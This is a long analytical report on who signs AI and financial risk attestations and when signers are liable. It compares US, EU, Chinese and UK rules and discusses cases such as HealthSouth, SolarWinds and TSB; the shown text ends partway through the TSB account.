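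The penalties for false statements fall mostly on the company. A developer that breaks the rules in section 4 faces up to $1 million per violation, and each day counts as a new violation. The same maximum applies to a material misrepresentation in the report it files after a verifier's assessment. That clause omits the word "knowingly," so the careless developer in the example might owe no penalty for the claim in its transparency report but owe one for repeating it to the Commerce Department.

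Verifiers must not knowingly misrepresent anything material, but the bill sets no fine for a verifier or partner who does, though the organization can lose its license. The organization can also lose its license if models it has verified fail to reach acceptable mitigation, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This gives verifiers good reason to look hard for faults, and perhaps also to list every conceivable fault. Verifiers would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe unless their willful misconduct caused death or serious physical injury. Few organizations might take the work without some such protection, given the possible damages, but it leaves the people who sign with limited personal exposure.

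Under the bill, the Secretary of Commerce could order a developer to suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone, including an executive, who willfully violated that order or directed someone else to could face up to ten years in prison. The bill contains no prison term for misdescribing how dangerous a model is.

Section 9 would also bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning third-party audits, incident reports or disclosures about catastrophic risk. This would probably prevent a state from reviving SB 1047's signed statement, because the statement discloses how a developer manages catastrophic risk. California's privacy filing would probably survive because it concerns other harms.

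The FRONTIER Act has moved slowly. In late August, Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, wanted a markup in September, meaning a committee session to amend the bill and vote on it. He also wanted to add language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) found in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. The FRONTIER Act will lapse if it has not passed by the end of the current Congress in early January 2027.

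### The pledge at the White House

In late September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of the largest US AI companies signed a set of safety standards known as the Joint Commitment. The standards are voluntary, as reported in CBS News' *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls* (2026), and carry no penalties.

It also differs from an attestation to a risk assessment, in which an executive describes something that has already happened and the description can be checked against records. The company chiefs were promising how they would act in future. In the example, the developer's chief executive might have broken that promise by releasing a poorly tested model, but would not have made a false statement about the tests. The signatures may still have some value, since it is awkward for a chief executive to abandon a promise made publicly alongside the president.

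### Signatures in the EU and China

Article 47 of the EU AI Act requires a signed declaration of conformity for each "high-risk" AI system, a category that includes software for hiring and credit scoring. The provider, usually the company that developed the system, declares on its sole responsibility that the system conforms to the act. The declaration must include the signer's name and function and the party they sign for. The act borrows this requirement from product law, under which manufacturers of toys and elevators already sign a declaration of conformity before selling them in Europe.

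To conform to the EU's rules, a provider must have a risk management process that reduces the system's remaining risk to a level the provider judges acceptable. A person who signs for conformity therefore also signs indirectly for a conclusion about risk, much as SB 1047's officer would have done. In Europe, someone at the vendor of the hiring software from the California example would have to sign that it meets requirements on accuracy, data quality and human oversight. California's privacy rules don't require any executive to do this.

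But the act does not say how senior the signer must be, so a compliance manager could sign the declaration. For hiring software and most other high-risk uses, no outside body checks the system first. If the declaration is wrong, the provider can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher, but the act sets no separate fine for the signer. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing most of them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring.

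General-purpose models don't need a declaration of conformity. Their developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the act. Under its safety chapter, a developer of the most capable models gives the EU's AI Office a report on each one, explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also assign responsibility for these risks within its management. The company joins the code as an organization, and no particular executive has to certify the reports. The Commission can fine a company that negligently supplies incorrect information, so the developer in the example could be fined even if it hadn't lied.

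China appears to have gone furthest in requiring named people to sign risk assessments. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must assess the service's security and register it with the authorities. In October 2023 a Chinese standards committee published draft requirements for these assessments. If a company did its own assessment, at least three people had to sign the report together: its legal representative and the people in charge of the overall assessment and the legality section. The national standard that took effect in November 2025 may not have kept this requirement, although some accounts present it as current.

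The Chinese signers would at least be vouching for something measurable. The assessors record whether the service meets each clause of the standard. One test uses a sample of at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. Much of the assessment concerns political content, discrimination and infringement of people's rights, so the signatures would be little evidence of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. With three signers, each could vouch for the part they know about, although each may assume that the other two have been careful.

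### The rules compared

| Rule | Who signs | What the signer states | If it is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | Chief technology officer or someone more senior | The developer complied, and how the signer checked | Civil penalty for the developer, but only after harm or an imminent threat |
| California SB 53 (in force) | No officer | Nothing; the company must not mislead | Up to $1 million per violation for the company |
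| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Apparently no officer | Nothing; the company publishes a safety framework | Company fines of up to $1 million for a first violation of the act |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Apparently no officer | Nothing; independent audits start in 2028 | No penalty specific to an officer's signature |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Lead auditor; verifier's lead partner | The audit results; the accuracy of the verifier's report and whether fixes are adequate | The verifier can lose its license; the bill sets no fine for the auditor |
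| Joint Commitment (voluntary) | Company chiefs | A promise to follow safety standards | No penalty |
| EU declaration of conformity | A named person acting for the provider | The system conforms to the AI Act | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue for the provider |
| EU code of practice (voluntary) | The company, on joining | A commitment to assess and report risks | The same maximum fine, if the company breaches the act |
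| China's security assessment (2023 draft) | At least three responsible people | The results for each clause of the standard | Regulators can order corrections or suspend the service |

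## How do sub-certifications work?

US companies collect sub-certifications for their financial reports, although no law requires them to. They adopted the practice because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes two executives certify reports that many other people helped prepare.

### What the two executives certify

Section 302 of the *Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002* requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to each certify every quarterly and annual report the company files with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US securities regulator. Each certifies that they have reviewed the report and that, as far as they know, it contains no untrue statement of a material fact, omits nothing needed to keep it from being misleading, and "fairly presents" the company's finances. A fact is material, roughly speaking, if it would matter to a reasonable investor.

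The rest of the certification concerns how the company gathers its information. The two executives accept responsibility for its internal controls (the procedures that keep its records accurate) and state that they have recently evaluated them. They also state that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any serious weakness in the controls and any fraud, however small, by managers or by employees with a significant role in them.

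Sub-certifications exist because the executives must design the controls so that material information "is made known to such officers by others" in the company. Congress evidently expected the executives to depend on other people for that information.

The SEC implemented section 302 in *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports* (2002). Executives must sign the certification themselves and may not change its wording, even trivially. But the SEC did not prescribe how they should check a report before signing, and expected each company to develop a process that suited its business. It also read "fairly presents" broadly. Executives certify that the report does not give investors a misleading picture, and a report can mislead even if it follows every accounting rule.

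Section 906 adds a shorter certification, which Congress placed in the criminal title of the U.S. Code. The same two executives state that the report fully complies with the reporting requirements and fairly presents the company's condition and results. An executive commits a crime under this section only by certifying a report that they know does not meet these standards. The maximum penalty is 10 years in prison and a $1 million fine, or 20 years and $5 million if the false certification is also willful.

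Facing those penalties, executives wanted written assurances from their subordinates. Robert Zito's *SOX 302 Certifications* (2007) calls sub-certifications "the creature of attorneys, accountants and consultants," designed both to support the executives' certifications and to protect the executives. Those two purposes can conflict. Protecting executives tends to produce a broad, legalistic form that covers everything, but gathering information requires specific questions. Zito doubted that the broad forms were much use.

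### From scoping to the final signature

The best recent account of the practice is EY's *Optimizing your sub-certification process for resilience and disruption* (2026). The accounting firm and the Society for Corporate Governance, a professional association, surveyed 102 companies in November and December 2025. All were public except one, which had publicly traded debt. Ninety-two percent said they routinely had employees complete sub-certifications every quarter. Companies that belong to a governance association may well be more careful than average. They were also describing their own procedures, so the survey is good evidence of how companies build these chains but not of how well the chains work.

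A chain is meant to bring out facts that the records don't show. Suppose a sales manager at a manufacturer has privately promised a large customer that it can return $4 million of goods shipped in March. The order, invoice and delivery receipt all agree, and none mentions the promise, so the finance department counts the whole shipment as revenue for the quarter. It might have to count much less if it knew about the promise, so someone has to ask whether one was made.

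The company first scopes the process by working out what its report will claim and who would know if a claim were wrong. For example, revenue depends on sales terms, so the company needs to hear from someone who knows what its salespeople have agreed to. At 57% of the companies EY surveyed, the chief accounting officer or controller runs the process. That makes sense for accounts, but it may also mean that the people asked are mostly those the finance department already deals with.

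**Choosing the certifiers.** Half the companies had between 11 and 30 people sign each quarter, and one in four had 51 or more. Morrison (2018), in *Benchmarking*, reported on an earlier Society survey of about 100 companies in which 19% had 50 or more, so the number of signers may be growing, although the two samples could differ in other ways. Finance and accounting staff sign at 96% of companies, lawyers at 83% and heads of business units at 81%. Sales departments sign at only 18%, and manager-level staff at only 9%. Our sales manager probably signs nothing, and the company learns of the promise only if the head of the unit thinks to ask.

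Adding more signers may not help. Donald Meiers, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, complained that companies demand signatures from people who lack the responsibility or expertise to give them. He preferred to start with five or six people beyond the two executives and look among them for one or two who would "tell it like it is." That might work at a small company, but at a manufacturer with 40 sales offices, those five or six people would have to question many others.

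About 79% of companies send out the sub-certification questionnaire after the quarter ends, and most allow two weeks or less for a reply. Companies most often ask people to acknowledge that they have complied with the internal controls in their area (85%) and with the rules they are responsible for (82%). Fewer ask about particular facts, such as events since the quarter ended (58%) or undisclosed problems with vendors, suppliers, customers or partners (49%). The question about undisclosed problems is the most likely to reveal the promised return. Only 3% ask whether anyone used AI to produce the information.

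Stephen Poss, another lawyer in the Compliance Week article, recommends tailoring each form to what the signer personally knows. BCLP's *Is it time to take a fresh look at disclosure controls* gives the same advice and warns against simply repeating the executives' certification. Yet 68% of the companies EY surveyed use the same questionnaire for everyone. A unit head can honestly sign "I have complied with applicable controls" without thinking about returns, but it is much harder to sign "nobody in my unit has promised a customer that it may return goods" without checking first.

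**Exceptions.** Someone who cannot agree with a statement as written should sign it with an exception, such as "true except for one customer's right to return $4 million of goods." Executives learn mainly from these exceptions, since forms without them only confirm the assumptions in the draft report. Many companies surveyed by EY said their process had never, or only infrequently, identified a concern worth pursuing. Staff may have already fixed most problems by the time they signed, or they may have signed without checking. One company said the forms prompt conversations and edits to draft disclosures even when nobody reports a formal concern, which would be a benefit that the survey's numbers don't measure.

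Training might help to separate these explanations, but about 44% of companies have no formal process for preparing new certifiers, and only 3% require regular training.

**Escalation.** Some people return their forms late or refuse to sign. Nearly three-quarters of companies follow up on late forms informally, while 14% automatically refer them to the next level of management. Lynn (2022), writing on a blog for securities lawyers, suggests asking whether the company has a plan for someone who refuses to sign. It should, because a refusal may be the most informative response it gets all year. When a form raises a concern, finance or accounting usually investigates, but about a third of companies have no formal process for this. At the manufacturer, the controller would need to read the customer's agreement, estimate returns and find out whether other salespeople have made similar promises.

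**Review by a disclosure committee.** A disclosure committee is a group of senior staff who decide what the company has to disclose. The SEC recommended such committees in 2002 and suggested including the heads of accounting, legal, risk management and investor relations. They are still optional, but EY's *Navigating change* reports that 96% of public companies in a 2024 survey had one. Surprisingly, 44% of companies in the newer survey run sub-certifications as a separate process. A committee that never sees the exceptions could approve the manufacturer's revenue figure without hearing about the $4 million.

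**The final signature.** The chief executive and finance chief review the report and whatever their subordinates have sent them, ask questions and sign. If the unit heads sign on April 10 and the company files on May 5, something could change in the 25 days between. BCLP therefore advises companies to confirm just before filing that nothing material has changed since their inquiries, and to keep the supporting documents on file.

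Sub-certification can also change how people behave, sometimes for the worse. In an experiment reported in Lowe, Pope and Samuels's *An Examination of Financial Sub-certification and Timing of Fraud Discovery*, participants felt less personal responsibility, and were less inclined to report a superior's fraud, when the superior had signed a sub-certification. Vance (2010), in *Subcertification and Relationship Quality*, found that having to sub-certify led subordinates to put more effort into an accounting estimate if they had a poor relationship with their manager, but less if the relationship was good. These are experiments, and stated intentions are a rough guide to what employees do when their jobs are at stake. Still, both results fit a worry in FindLaw's guide that, once enough people have signed, nobody knows who is ultimately responsible.

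### Twelve statements about a loan model

Suppose the lender in the earlier example, which uses software to decide loan applications, licenses its credit model from an outside vendor. An executive is about to sign a statement that the lender has validated the model it is using. Five people might support that signature with 12 statements.

| Who signs | What they state | What they cannot vouch for |
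|---|---|---|
| Data owner | (1) The validators received every loan application from 2024. (2) "Default" means 90 days late throughout the data. (3) The live software receives the same kinds of information as the test did. | Whether refused applicants would have repaid |
| Head of validation | (4) Version 3.2 predicted defaults within the lender's limits. (5) The team compared approval rates for men and women. (6) The validation report lists every unresolved problem. | How the model treats applicants unlike any in the test |
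| Head of security | (7) Only approved people and systems can change the model. (8) The logs show no unapproved change this quarter. | Whether the approved changes were wise |
| Legal reviewer | (9) The assessment covers everything the law requires. (10) The refusal letters meet legal requirements. | Whether the test results are right |
| Vendor | (11) The documents it supplied describe version 3.2. (12) It has disclosed every serious defect it knows of. | How the lender uses the scores |

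Each statement is narrow enough that its signer can check it, or at least knows whom to ask. Exceptions matter here as much as in financial accounts. For example, the Federal Reserve and other regulators accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. They suggest limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely in that case. The head of validation would then have to qualify statement 4, and the executive would need to know what limits were in place.

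The vendor's statements are probably the hardest to get. EY found that companies collect sub-certifications almost exclusively from their own people, so financial practice offers little precedent for asking an outsider. A vendor also wants to keep its customers and protect its trade secrets, and its lawyers will want to qualify as many statements as they can with "to the best of our knowledge". The lender would be wise to use the contract to require the vendor to sign and to give notice of updates.

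Even a cooperative vendor's signature would provide little assurance by itself. The bank regulators say that sound practice includes understanding a purchased model's design, development data and performance, and continuing to compare its predictions with actual outcomes, even if the vendor withholds the code. If the validators never saw the vendor's training data, they should record that as an exception.

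### The odds that all twelve are right

Suppose an executive relies on 12 statements from subordinates, and each has a 3% chance of being materially wrong, independently of the others. The chance that all 12 are right is 0.97^12, or about 69%, so at least one would be materially wrong about three times in ten.

The 3% error rate is only an illustration. For a 95% chance that all 12 statements are right, the error rate for each would have to fall to about 0.4%. With 50 statements at 3%, the chance that all are right would be about 22%. A reviewer who caught and corrected half of the errors would raise the figure for 12 statements from 69% to 83%, so a week of review seems more useful than a week spent collecting another dozen signatures.

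The assumption of independence is more questionable. The validators test the model on the data owner's file, and the legal reviewer relies on the validators' report. If the file leaves out every application made through the lender's phone app, several statements could be wrong at once. The chance that all 12 statements are right is 97% if they are always right or wrong together, and 64% if no two errors ever coincide.

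Connected errors are better for the executive on this measure, but they make 12 signatures little more useful than one. The statements would agree with each other even when they were wrong, so their agreement would give the executive almost no information. The bank regulators similarly advise banks to assess model risk in aggregate as well as model by model, because reliance on common data, assumptions or methods can affect several models at the same time. A lender could check for this among its sub-certifiers by asking how many of them got their facts from the same spreadsheet.

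### When every statement is true

The executive's attestation can also be wrong when all 12 statements are right, which the arithmetic ignores. Suppose the validators finish testing version 3.2 on February 10. On March 3 the vendor installs version 3.3, which changes how the model treats applicants with gaps in their employment history. The new version refuses many more people returning from parental leave. On March 31 the executive signs that the lender has validated the model it is using, although the validators tested only version 3.2.

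That statement is false, but every supporting statement is true. Version 3.2 passed its tests, and the vendor's documents describe that version. The live software receives the same kinds of information as before. The logs show no unapproved change, because the contract allows the vendor to install updates and the security team had approved the vendor's access. The vendor knows of no serious defect in the update. The legal reviewer checked the assessment in February, and it covered everything the law required.

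Everyone in this chain made their own statement honestly and carefully. But the executive also needed a 13th statement, that the version now used to decide applications is the one the validators tested, and it was no one's job to make it. A chain divided by department can easily leave this kind of gap, because each department describes its own work and the missing fact is about how two departments' work fits together.

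BCLP's advice to check for material changes just before filing would help if someone can detect a change. The head of lending operations could ask the vendor, or look up the version number if the software displays one. A more reliable check is to keep 500 test applications from the February validation and run them again on March 30. If the scores differ, something has changed. Matching scores would be good but incomplete evidence that nothing has, since the update might affect only applicants unlike those 500. The lender would want the 500 to include some applicants with employment gaps, but it would have to think of that in advance.

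### What carries over to AI

Much of the procedure can be the same for a credit model as for revenue. In both cases, a company can decide which claims need support, ask the people who know, invite them to report exceptions, investigate those exceptions and check for late changes. Baker McKenzie also suggests sub-certifications for California's cybersecurity filing. They should work well for the filing's declaration about influencing the auditor, because managers can support it without understanding any software.

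An accountant's statement has a good deal of support that an AI validator's lacks. A recognized body sets US accounting standards, and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act funds it through fees on public companies so that it has an "independent, stable source of funding." An outsider can look up the principles when a controller states that the revenue figure follows them, but when the head of validation states that version 3.2 is "within the lender's limits," those limits are ones the lender chose.

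Regulators offer little guidance even for credit scoring, one of the better-established uses of models. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) lists a 1997 guide to examining credit-scoring models among the documents that regulators withdrew in April 2026. The replacement guidance is general and non-binding, and it excludes generative AI. KPMG's *Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that the regulators still plan to request information about generative AI models. Someone asked to certify that a chatbot is "adequately tested" would have even less guidance to judge it by.

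Accounts also consist largely of records that can be checked against other records. Zito notes that internal control over financial reporting includes keeping records that accurately reflect transactions. If the ledger shows $2 million in the bank, the bank has its own figure and its own reasons for getting it right. Even the sales manager's secret promise would be discovered when the goods came back. But when the lender wrongly refuses an applicant, there is no similar evidence of the mistake.

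But some facts about AI systems can be reconciled in much the same way. The lender can compare the number of applications it received with the number the software scored, or the version number in the test report with the one in the live system. Statements 1 and 8 in the table can be checked like this, so an executive could reasonably trust them about as much as a statement about invoices. There is no comparable check for statement 12, that the vendor has disclosed every serious defect it knows of. The 12 statements therefore differ considerably in strength as evidence, and the executive would do better to weigh each one than to count the signatures.

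Another difference is that a model can change while people are signing, because the vendor can update it on any day. A financial quarter has already ended by then, so what happened in it is fixed, even if the company later learns more about it. Most companies send out forms for their accounts after the period ends, but this would be a poor practice for a lender to copy unless it also freezes the model or repeats its checks before the executive signs.

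Financial accounts don't rely on sub-certifications alone. As FindLaw explains in a separate article on the SEC's rules, independent auditors also attest to management's annual report on its internal controls. Our lender's 12 statements have no such outside check unless the lender pays for one.

These procedures have not made financial reporting reliable enough to satisfy its critics. Cunningham (2025), in testimony to the House Financial Services Committee, argued that companies had inadvertently come to design their controls "for auditability rather than effectiveness," and that corrections to published accounts remain common. Sub-certification of AI risk assessments could easily develop the same problem. Documenting that all 30 engineers completed their training is simpler than finding out whether the model is refusing loan applicants who would have repaid, and whoever has to collect the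 forms will tend to write questions about the training.

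## How much must a signer check, and when is relying on others a defence?

How much a signer must check, and when they can rely on others, depends on which law applies. In the United States, an executive prosecuted for certifying a false financial report can usually avoid conviction if they honestly believed what their staff told them. A senior manager at a British bank can be fined despite an honest belief if a reasonable person in the same job would have asked more questions. The standards in California's perjury law and New York's cybersecurity rule fall between these two.

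Suppose a retailer's 60-page assessment of its hiring software states that analysts tested the current version for age bias. They actually tested the previous version, as a version number in an appendix shows. An executive must sign a statement that the assessment is accurate. One executive, the non-reader, signs without opening the assessment. Another, the reader, reads all 60 pages but doesn't notice the version number.

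### Knowing that a report is false

Careless signers are best protected under the Sarbanes-Oxley offence of falsely certifying a company's accounts. Both levels of the offence in the U.S. Code's *Failure of corporate officers to certify financial reports* require the executive to know that the report falls short of the statute's requirements. The longer maximum sentence applies if the executive also acted "willfully," which in federal criminal law usually means knowing that the conduct was unlawful. Few executives who knowingly certify false accounts could plausibly claim they thought it was legal, so the two levels may overlap almost completely.

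If the same threshold applied to the retailer's assessment, the reader would be safe. The non-reader probably would be too, because someone who never opened the document did not know what was wrong with it. The exception is willful blindness. In *Global-Tech v. SEB*, a 2011 patent case that drew on criminal law, the US Supreme Court treated a person as knowing a fact if they believed it was highly probable and took deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. A jury could find knowledge if an analyst had warned the non-reader about the appendix and the non-reader had left the file closed for that reason, but not if the non-reader had simply been lazy.

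The act's other certification, in section 302, makes it easier to catch an executive who signs without reading, because the executive also states that they have reviewed the report. An executive who hasn't reviewed it knows that this statement is false, whether or not the accounts are accurate. The certification carries no criminal penalty of its own, but the SEC can sue over it. California's privacy agency dropped a similar statement from its draft rules, which removed the easiest way to prove that an executive had sworn to something without reviewing it.

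### HealthSouth's chief executive

Richard Scrushy founded HealthSouth, an Alabama-based chain of rehabilitation hospitals, and was the first chief executive to stand trial under Sarbanes-Oxley. In August 2002, a few weeks after the act passed, he certified the company's quarterly report. By then, HealthSouth had been inflating its profits for years, by about $2.7 billion in total.

Nobody disputed that the accounts were false. Fifteen former executives pleaded guilty, including all five people who had served as finance chief, and several of them testified that Scrushy knew. One finance chief, William Owens, had secretly recorded conversations with him for the FBI. An honest chief executive could also have noticed warning signs, such as the internal auditors' lack of access to the company's main corporate ledger. Scrushy's lawyers argued that his subordinates had hidden the fraud from him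 and were blaming him to shorten their sentences.

In June 2005 the jury acquitted Scrushy on all 36 counts. The verdict meant only that prosecutors had not proved beyond a reasonable doubt that he knew about the fraud. In 2007 he settled the SEC's civil case for $81 million, without admitting or denying the allegations, and accepted a ban on running public companies. Two years later an Alabama judge, deciding a shareholders' lawsuit on the lower civil standard of proof, found that Scrushy had known about the fraud and taken part in it, and ordered him to pay almost $2.9 billion.

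A signer's defence of "my staff deceived me" is therefore strongest in a criminal court, even when the staff deny it, but it can fail there too. Three months before Scrushy's acquittal, a New York jury convicted Bernard Ebbers, the chief executive of the telecoms company WorldCom, who had also said that he knew nothing of his finance chief's fraud. The judge had told jurors that they could treat deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge.

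At HealthSouth, the people supplying figures to the chief executive, Richard Scrushy, were committing the fraud. A sub-certification from any of them would have been worthless as evidence that the figures were accurate, although it might have helped his defence. A test based on knowledge is awkward because the more signed assurances an executive collects, the harder it is to prove that the executive knew the truth, even if the assurances are unreliable.

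### SolarWinds and the person who signed upward

The SEC's case against SolarWinds targeted someone lower in the certification chain. SolarWinds sells software that companies and government agencies use to manage their networks. In 2020 it discovered that attackers had put malicious code into Orion, its most important product, and that it had delivered the compromised software to more than 18,000 customers. The SEC's *Complaint* (2023) accused the company and Timothy Brown, who ran its security program, of misleading investors about its defenses. The SEC did not sue the chief executive or finance chief.

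Brown had signed quarterly sub-certifications, and the SEC alleged that senior executives relied on them when preparing the company's public filings. He certified that certain controls were adequately designed and performed, and that "All discrepancies, issues or weaknesses have been communicated to the CFO and/or President."

According to the SEC, Brown knew of facts that contradicted this. In October 2018 he wrote in a presentation that the company's security left its critical assets "in a very vulnerable state." In June 2020 a US government agency reported suspicious behavior by Orion. In July Brown wrote to engineers that the company's internal systems were "not that resilient." In September an engineering manager asked him and others to accept the risk of old flaws in Orion because engineers could not keep up with the new ones. In October a cybersecurity firm reported an attack similar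 to the agency's, and Brown learned that month that the two were similar. The SEC alleged that he knew his certification was false, or was reckless or negligent in not knowing.

That is weaker evidence than a certification that SolarWinds was secure, because the controls Brown certified were "internal controls over financial reporting," and his share of them was the security of the computer systems behind the accounts. Elsewhere in its complaint, the SEC described the same forms as confirming that he had told executives about all material incidents. A person could reasonably read the sentence about "all discrepancies" that way, or as covering only problems that might corrupt the accounts. The form had been adapted from financial reporting, and it left unclear whether Brown, as head of security, was vouching for the company's security.

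No court decided which reading was right. In July 2024 a federal judge dismissed most of the case. According to Paul, Weiss' *SDNY Court Deals Blow to SEC Cyber Enforcement*, the judge held that "internal accounting controls" do not extend to cybersecurity controls. The only surviving claims concerned a statement on the company's website about its security practices. The judge found that the SEC had adequately alleged that Brown knew the statement was misleading or was at least reckless, but did not decide whether the allegations were true.

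The parties told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, but in November they agreed to dismiss the case permanently. McGuireWoods' *SEC Voluntarily Dismisses Landmark Enforcement Action Against SolarWinds and Its CISO* (2025) notes that their filing does not address what had changed. The SEC's notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), describes the decision as an exercise of the agency's discretion that does not necessarily reflect its position on any other case. Brown paid no penalty. The case is therefore weak authority on sub-certifications, showing only that a regulator was once willing to sue over them and chose to sue the subordinate who had signed.

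If a head of AI safety signs a statement that "all issues have been communicated," both that person and the executive above them should know whether "issues" means failed tests, known ways to defeat the safeguards, or every worry an engineer has raised in a chat message. Brown's colleagues had raised many such worries in chat messages, and the SEC quoted them at length.

### Swearing to what one doesn't know

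California's perjury law is stricter than Sarbanes-Oxley with signers who don't read what they sign. Section 118 of the California Penal Code makes it a crime to state willfully, under penalty of perjury, that a material matter is true while knowing it to be false. That alone would be close to the Sarbanes-Oxley threshold. But section 125 treats an "unqualified statement" of something the speaker does not know to be true as equivalent to a statement of something the speaker knows to be false, so signers who didn't read the document cannot defend themselves simply by saying they didn't know it was false.

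In *People v. Bass*, the California Court of Appeal considered a witness in roughly that position. The defendant argued that he had been intoxicated, that his testimony followed what a prescription form said on its face, and that he had not knowingly sworn to anything false. The court rejected this and added that he had at the very least spoken "rashly and recklessly" about something without knowing whether it was true, which might well be perjury. An executive who repeats an assessment's findings under oath without any idea whether they are right is likewise relying on what a document says.

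But the courts read section 125 together with section 118, so the prosecution must still prove willfulness. The California Court of Appeal (1959) distinguished Bass's case from an honest mistake. Alexi, a legal research service, quotes the California Supreme Court's 1998 decision in *People v. Hagen* on what willfulness means when someone asserts something they don't know to be true. The person must have spoken "with the consciousness that he did not know that it was true," and must have intended others to take the statement as fact.

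The reader is safe under this test because they read the assessment and believed it, so their mistake was honest. The non-reader might also be safe if, for example, the head of human resources had explained the tests to them the day before and they had no reason to doubt the explanation. They could then say that they believed the assessment and had grounds to. People learn most things from others, and it would be odd if an executive could swear only to what they had seen personally. A non-reader who asked nobody could not say this, because they knew when they signed that they didn't know whether the assessment was right.

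Senator Wiener was therefore right that good-faith mistakes about an AI model would not have been perjury under the early version of SB 1047. But an officer who had made no inquiry could have had trouble claiming good faith.

Because the rule covers only "unqualified" statements, signers can also protect themselves by qualifying theirs. A statement made "to the best of my knowledge, based on a report by our analysts" is true if the report existed and the signer believed it. California's privacy filing doesn't include a qualifier of this kind, but an executive could still truthfully swear that the retailer had four risk assessments without reading any of them, provided they had a reliable way of knowing the number. An executive who enters "four" only because that was last year's number is taking a risk.

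### New York's demand for evidence

New York's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks, insurers and other licensed firms, considers the basis for a certification as well as the signers' beliefs. Its cybersecurity regulation, Part 500, requires companies to assess their cyber risks and base their security programs on the results. Under section 500.17, each company must report every April whether it complied during the previous calendar year.

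According to a summary by ComplianceForge, which sells compliance documents, the company can make one of two filings. It can certify that it materially complied, or it can acknowledge that it did not, identify every section it failed to comply with and give a timetable for fixing the failures. The highest-ranking executive and the chief information security officer must both sign either filing. The second option is sensible because it gives an executive with doubts something honest to file. California's privacy filing has no equivalent option for a company that has missed an assessment.

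A certification must rest on data and documentation sufficient to determine and demonstrate compliance. Under the regulation, these can include reports and certifications from employees and outside vendors, so sub-certifications count as evidence, but having them does not prove that the evidence was sufficient. Big I New York's *The Cybersecurity Certification of Compliance Has Changed*, written for independent insurance agents, tells them to keep the supporting documents for five years. It also explains that if one person is both the top executive and the head of cybersecurity, that person signs in both places. The second signature then adds no independent review, as could happen at a four-person agency.

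Lawyers take the requirement to mean that signers must review the evidence themselves. JD Supra's *Are You Ready for It?* advises that signing also certifies that both executives have reviewed the supporting data and documentation. On that reading, an executive who signs without reviewing this material makes a false statement, even if the company's security was excellent. An executive who does review it has done what the rule requires of a signer, but the company has still filed an incorrect certification if a flaw in the assessment was serious enough that the company did not materially comply.

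Cooley's *Upcoming compliance certification* describes the certifications as "affirmative representations." It notes that the 2026 filing was the first to cover all the requirements New York phased in between 2023 and 2025, so executives who signed it were vouching for more than in earlier years.

In October 2022, EyeMed Vision Care, which administers vision insurance, agreed to pay the department a $4.5 million penalty. Two years earlier, attackers had used a phishing email to get into a company mailbox containing more than six years of customers' data, including children's data. Nine employees shared the mailbox's password, and the company had not finished adding a second login step to its email system.

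EyeMed had filed a certification of compliance each year. On the form then in use, the board or a senior officer stated that they had reviewed documents, reports, certifications and opinions from employees and vendors "as necessary," and that, to the best of their knowledge, the company complied. This wording gave signers wide latitude to rely on others. The department still found the certifications improper, partly because EyeMed had never done an adequate risk assessment. The department thought such an assessment would have identified the danger of the shared mailbox.

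The department penalized EyeMed without fining the signer, and it did not need to show that the signer knew about the nine employees or the missing risk assessment. Somebody at EyeMed could have discovered the shared password just by asking who used the mailbox, but a signer who received favorable reports would have had no particular reason to ask. New York's approach penalizes the company when its practice does not match its paperwork, whatever the signer knew, so the company has a reason to look for mismatches.

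### Reasonable steps in the UK

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime, regulators can act against a senior manager who hasn't made a false statement. Parliament created the regime after the financial crisis, when regulators had found it difficult to hold individuals responsible for decisions that passed through many committees. It started for banks in March 2016 and later spread to insurers and most other financial firms. Each senior manager has a written statement of the areas they are responsible for, so regulators know whom to question if something goes wrong in one of them.

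The manager must take reasonable steps to ensure that their part of the business complies with the rules. Under a separate rule, a senior manager may delegate work but must take reasonable steps to choose an appropriate person and oversee how that person does it. The regulator has to show that the steps were inadequate, and it considers what the manager knew or ought to have known at the time. A manager who did not know about a problem may therefore still have to answer whether they should have known.

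The signer who did not read the assessment would probably fail this test if it concerned something important. A senior manager can't read every document, and a regulator might accept a trusted deputy reading this one and discussing it with the manager. But a manager who signs without making any inquiry has taken no step. The signer who did read the assessment would pass or fail depending on whether a competent person in that job would have noticed the version number. If the only sign was one line in an appendix, missing it seems forgivable. If the software supplier had announced a new version the month before, a reasonable manager would have checked which one the analysts tested, and spending an evening reading 60 pages would not make up for failing to ask.

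### The chief information officer of TSB

In the best-documented example of this test, an executive signed an assurance about a complicated computer system that somebody else had built. In April 2018 TSB, a British bank with 5.2 million customers, moved its accounts onto a new platform. The data arrived intact, but online banking, telephone banking and branch systems failed. The disruption affected 1.9 million customers, and the bank took about eight months to resolve it fully.

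The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined TSB £18.9 million for its part in this. It also fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, and gave its reasons in its *Final Notice* (2023). Doyle Clayton's *PRA fines the former Chief Information Officer of TSB Bank* records that this was the first time the PRA had penalized a senior manager for breaking the conduct rules.

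SABIS, a technology subsidiary of TSB's Spanish parent bank, Sabadell, built the platform and was going to run it. Abarca had led the Spanish arm of SABIS before he joined TSB. SABIS relied on 85 subcontractors, and TSB had no direct contract with most of them.

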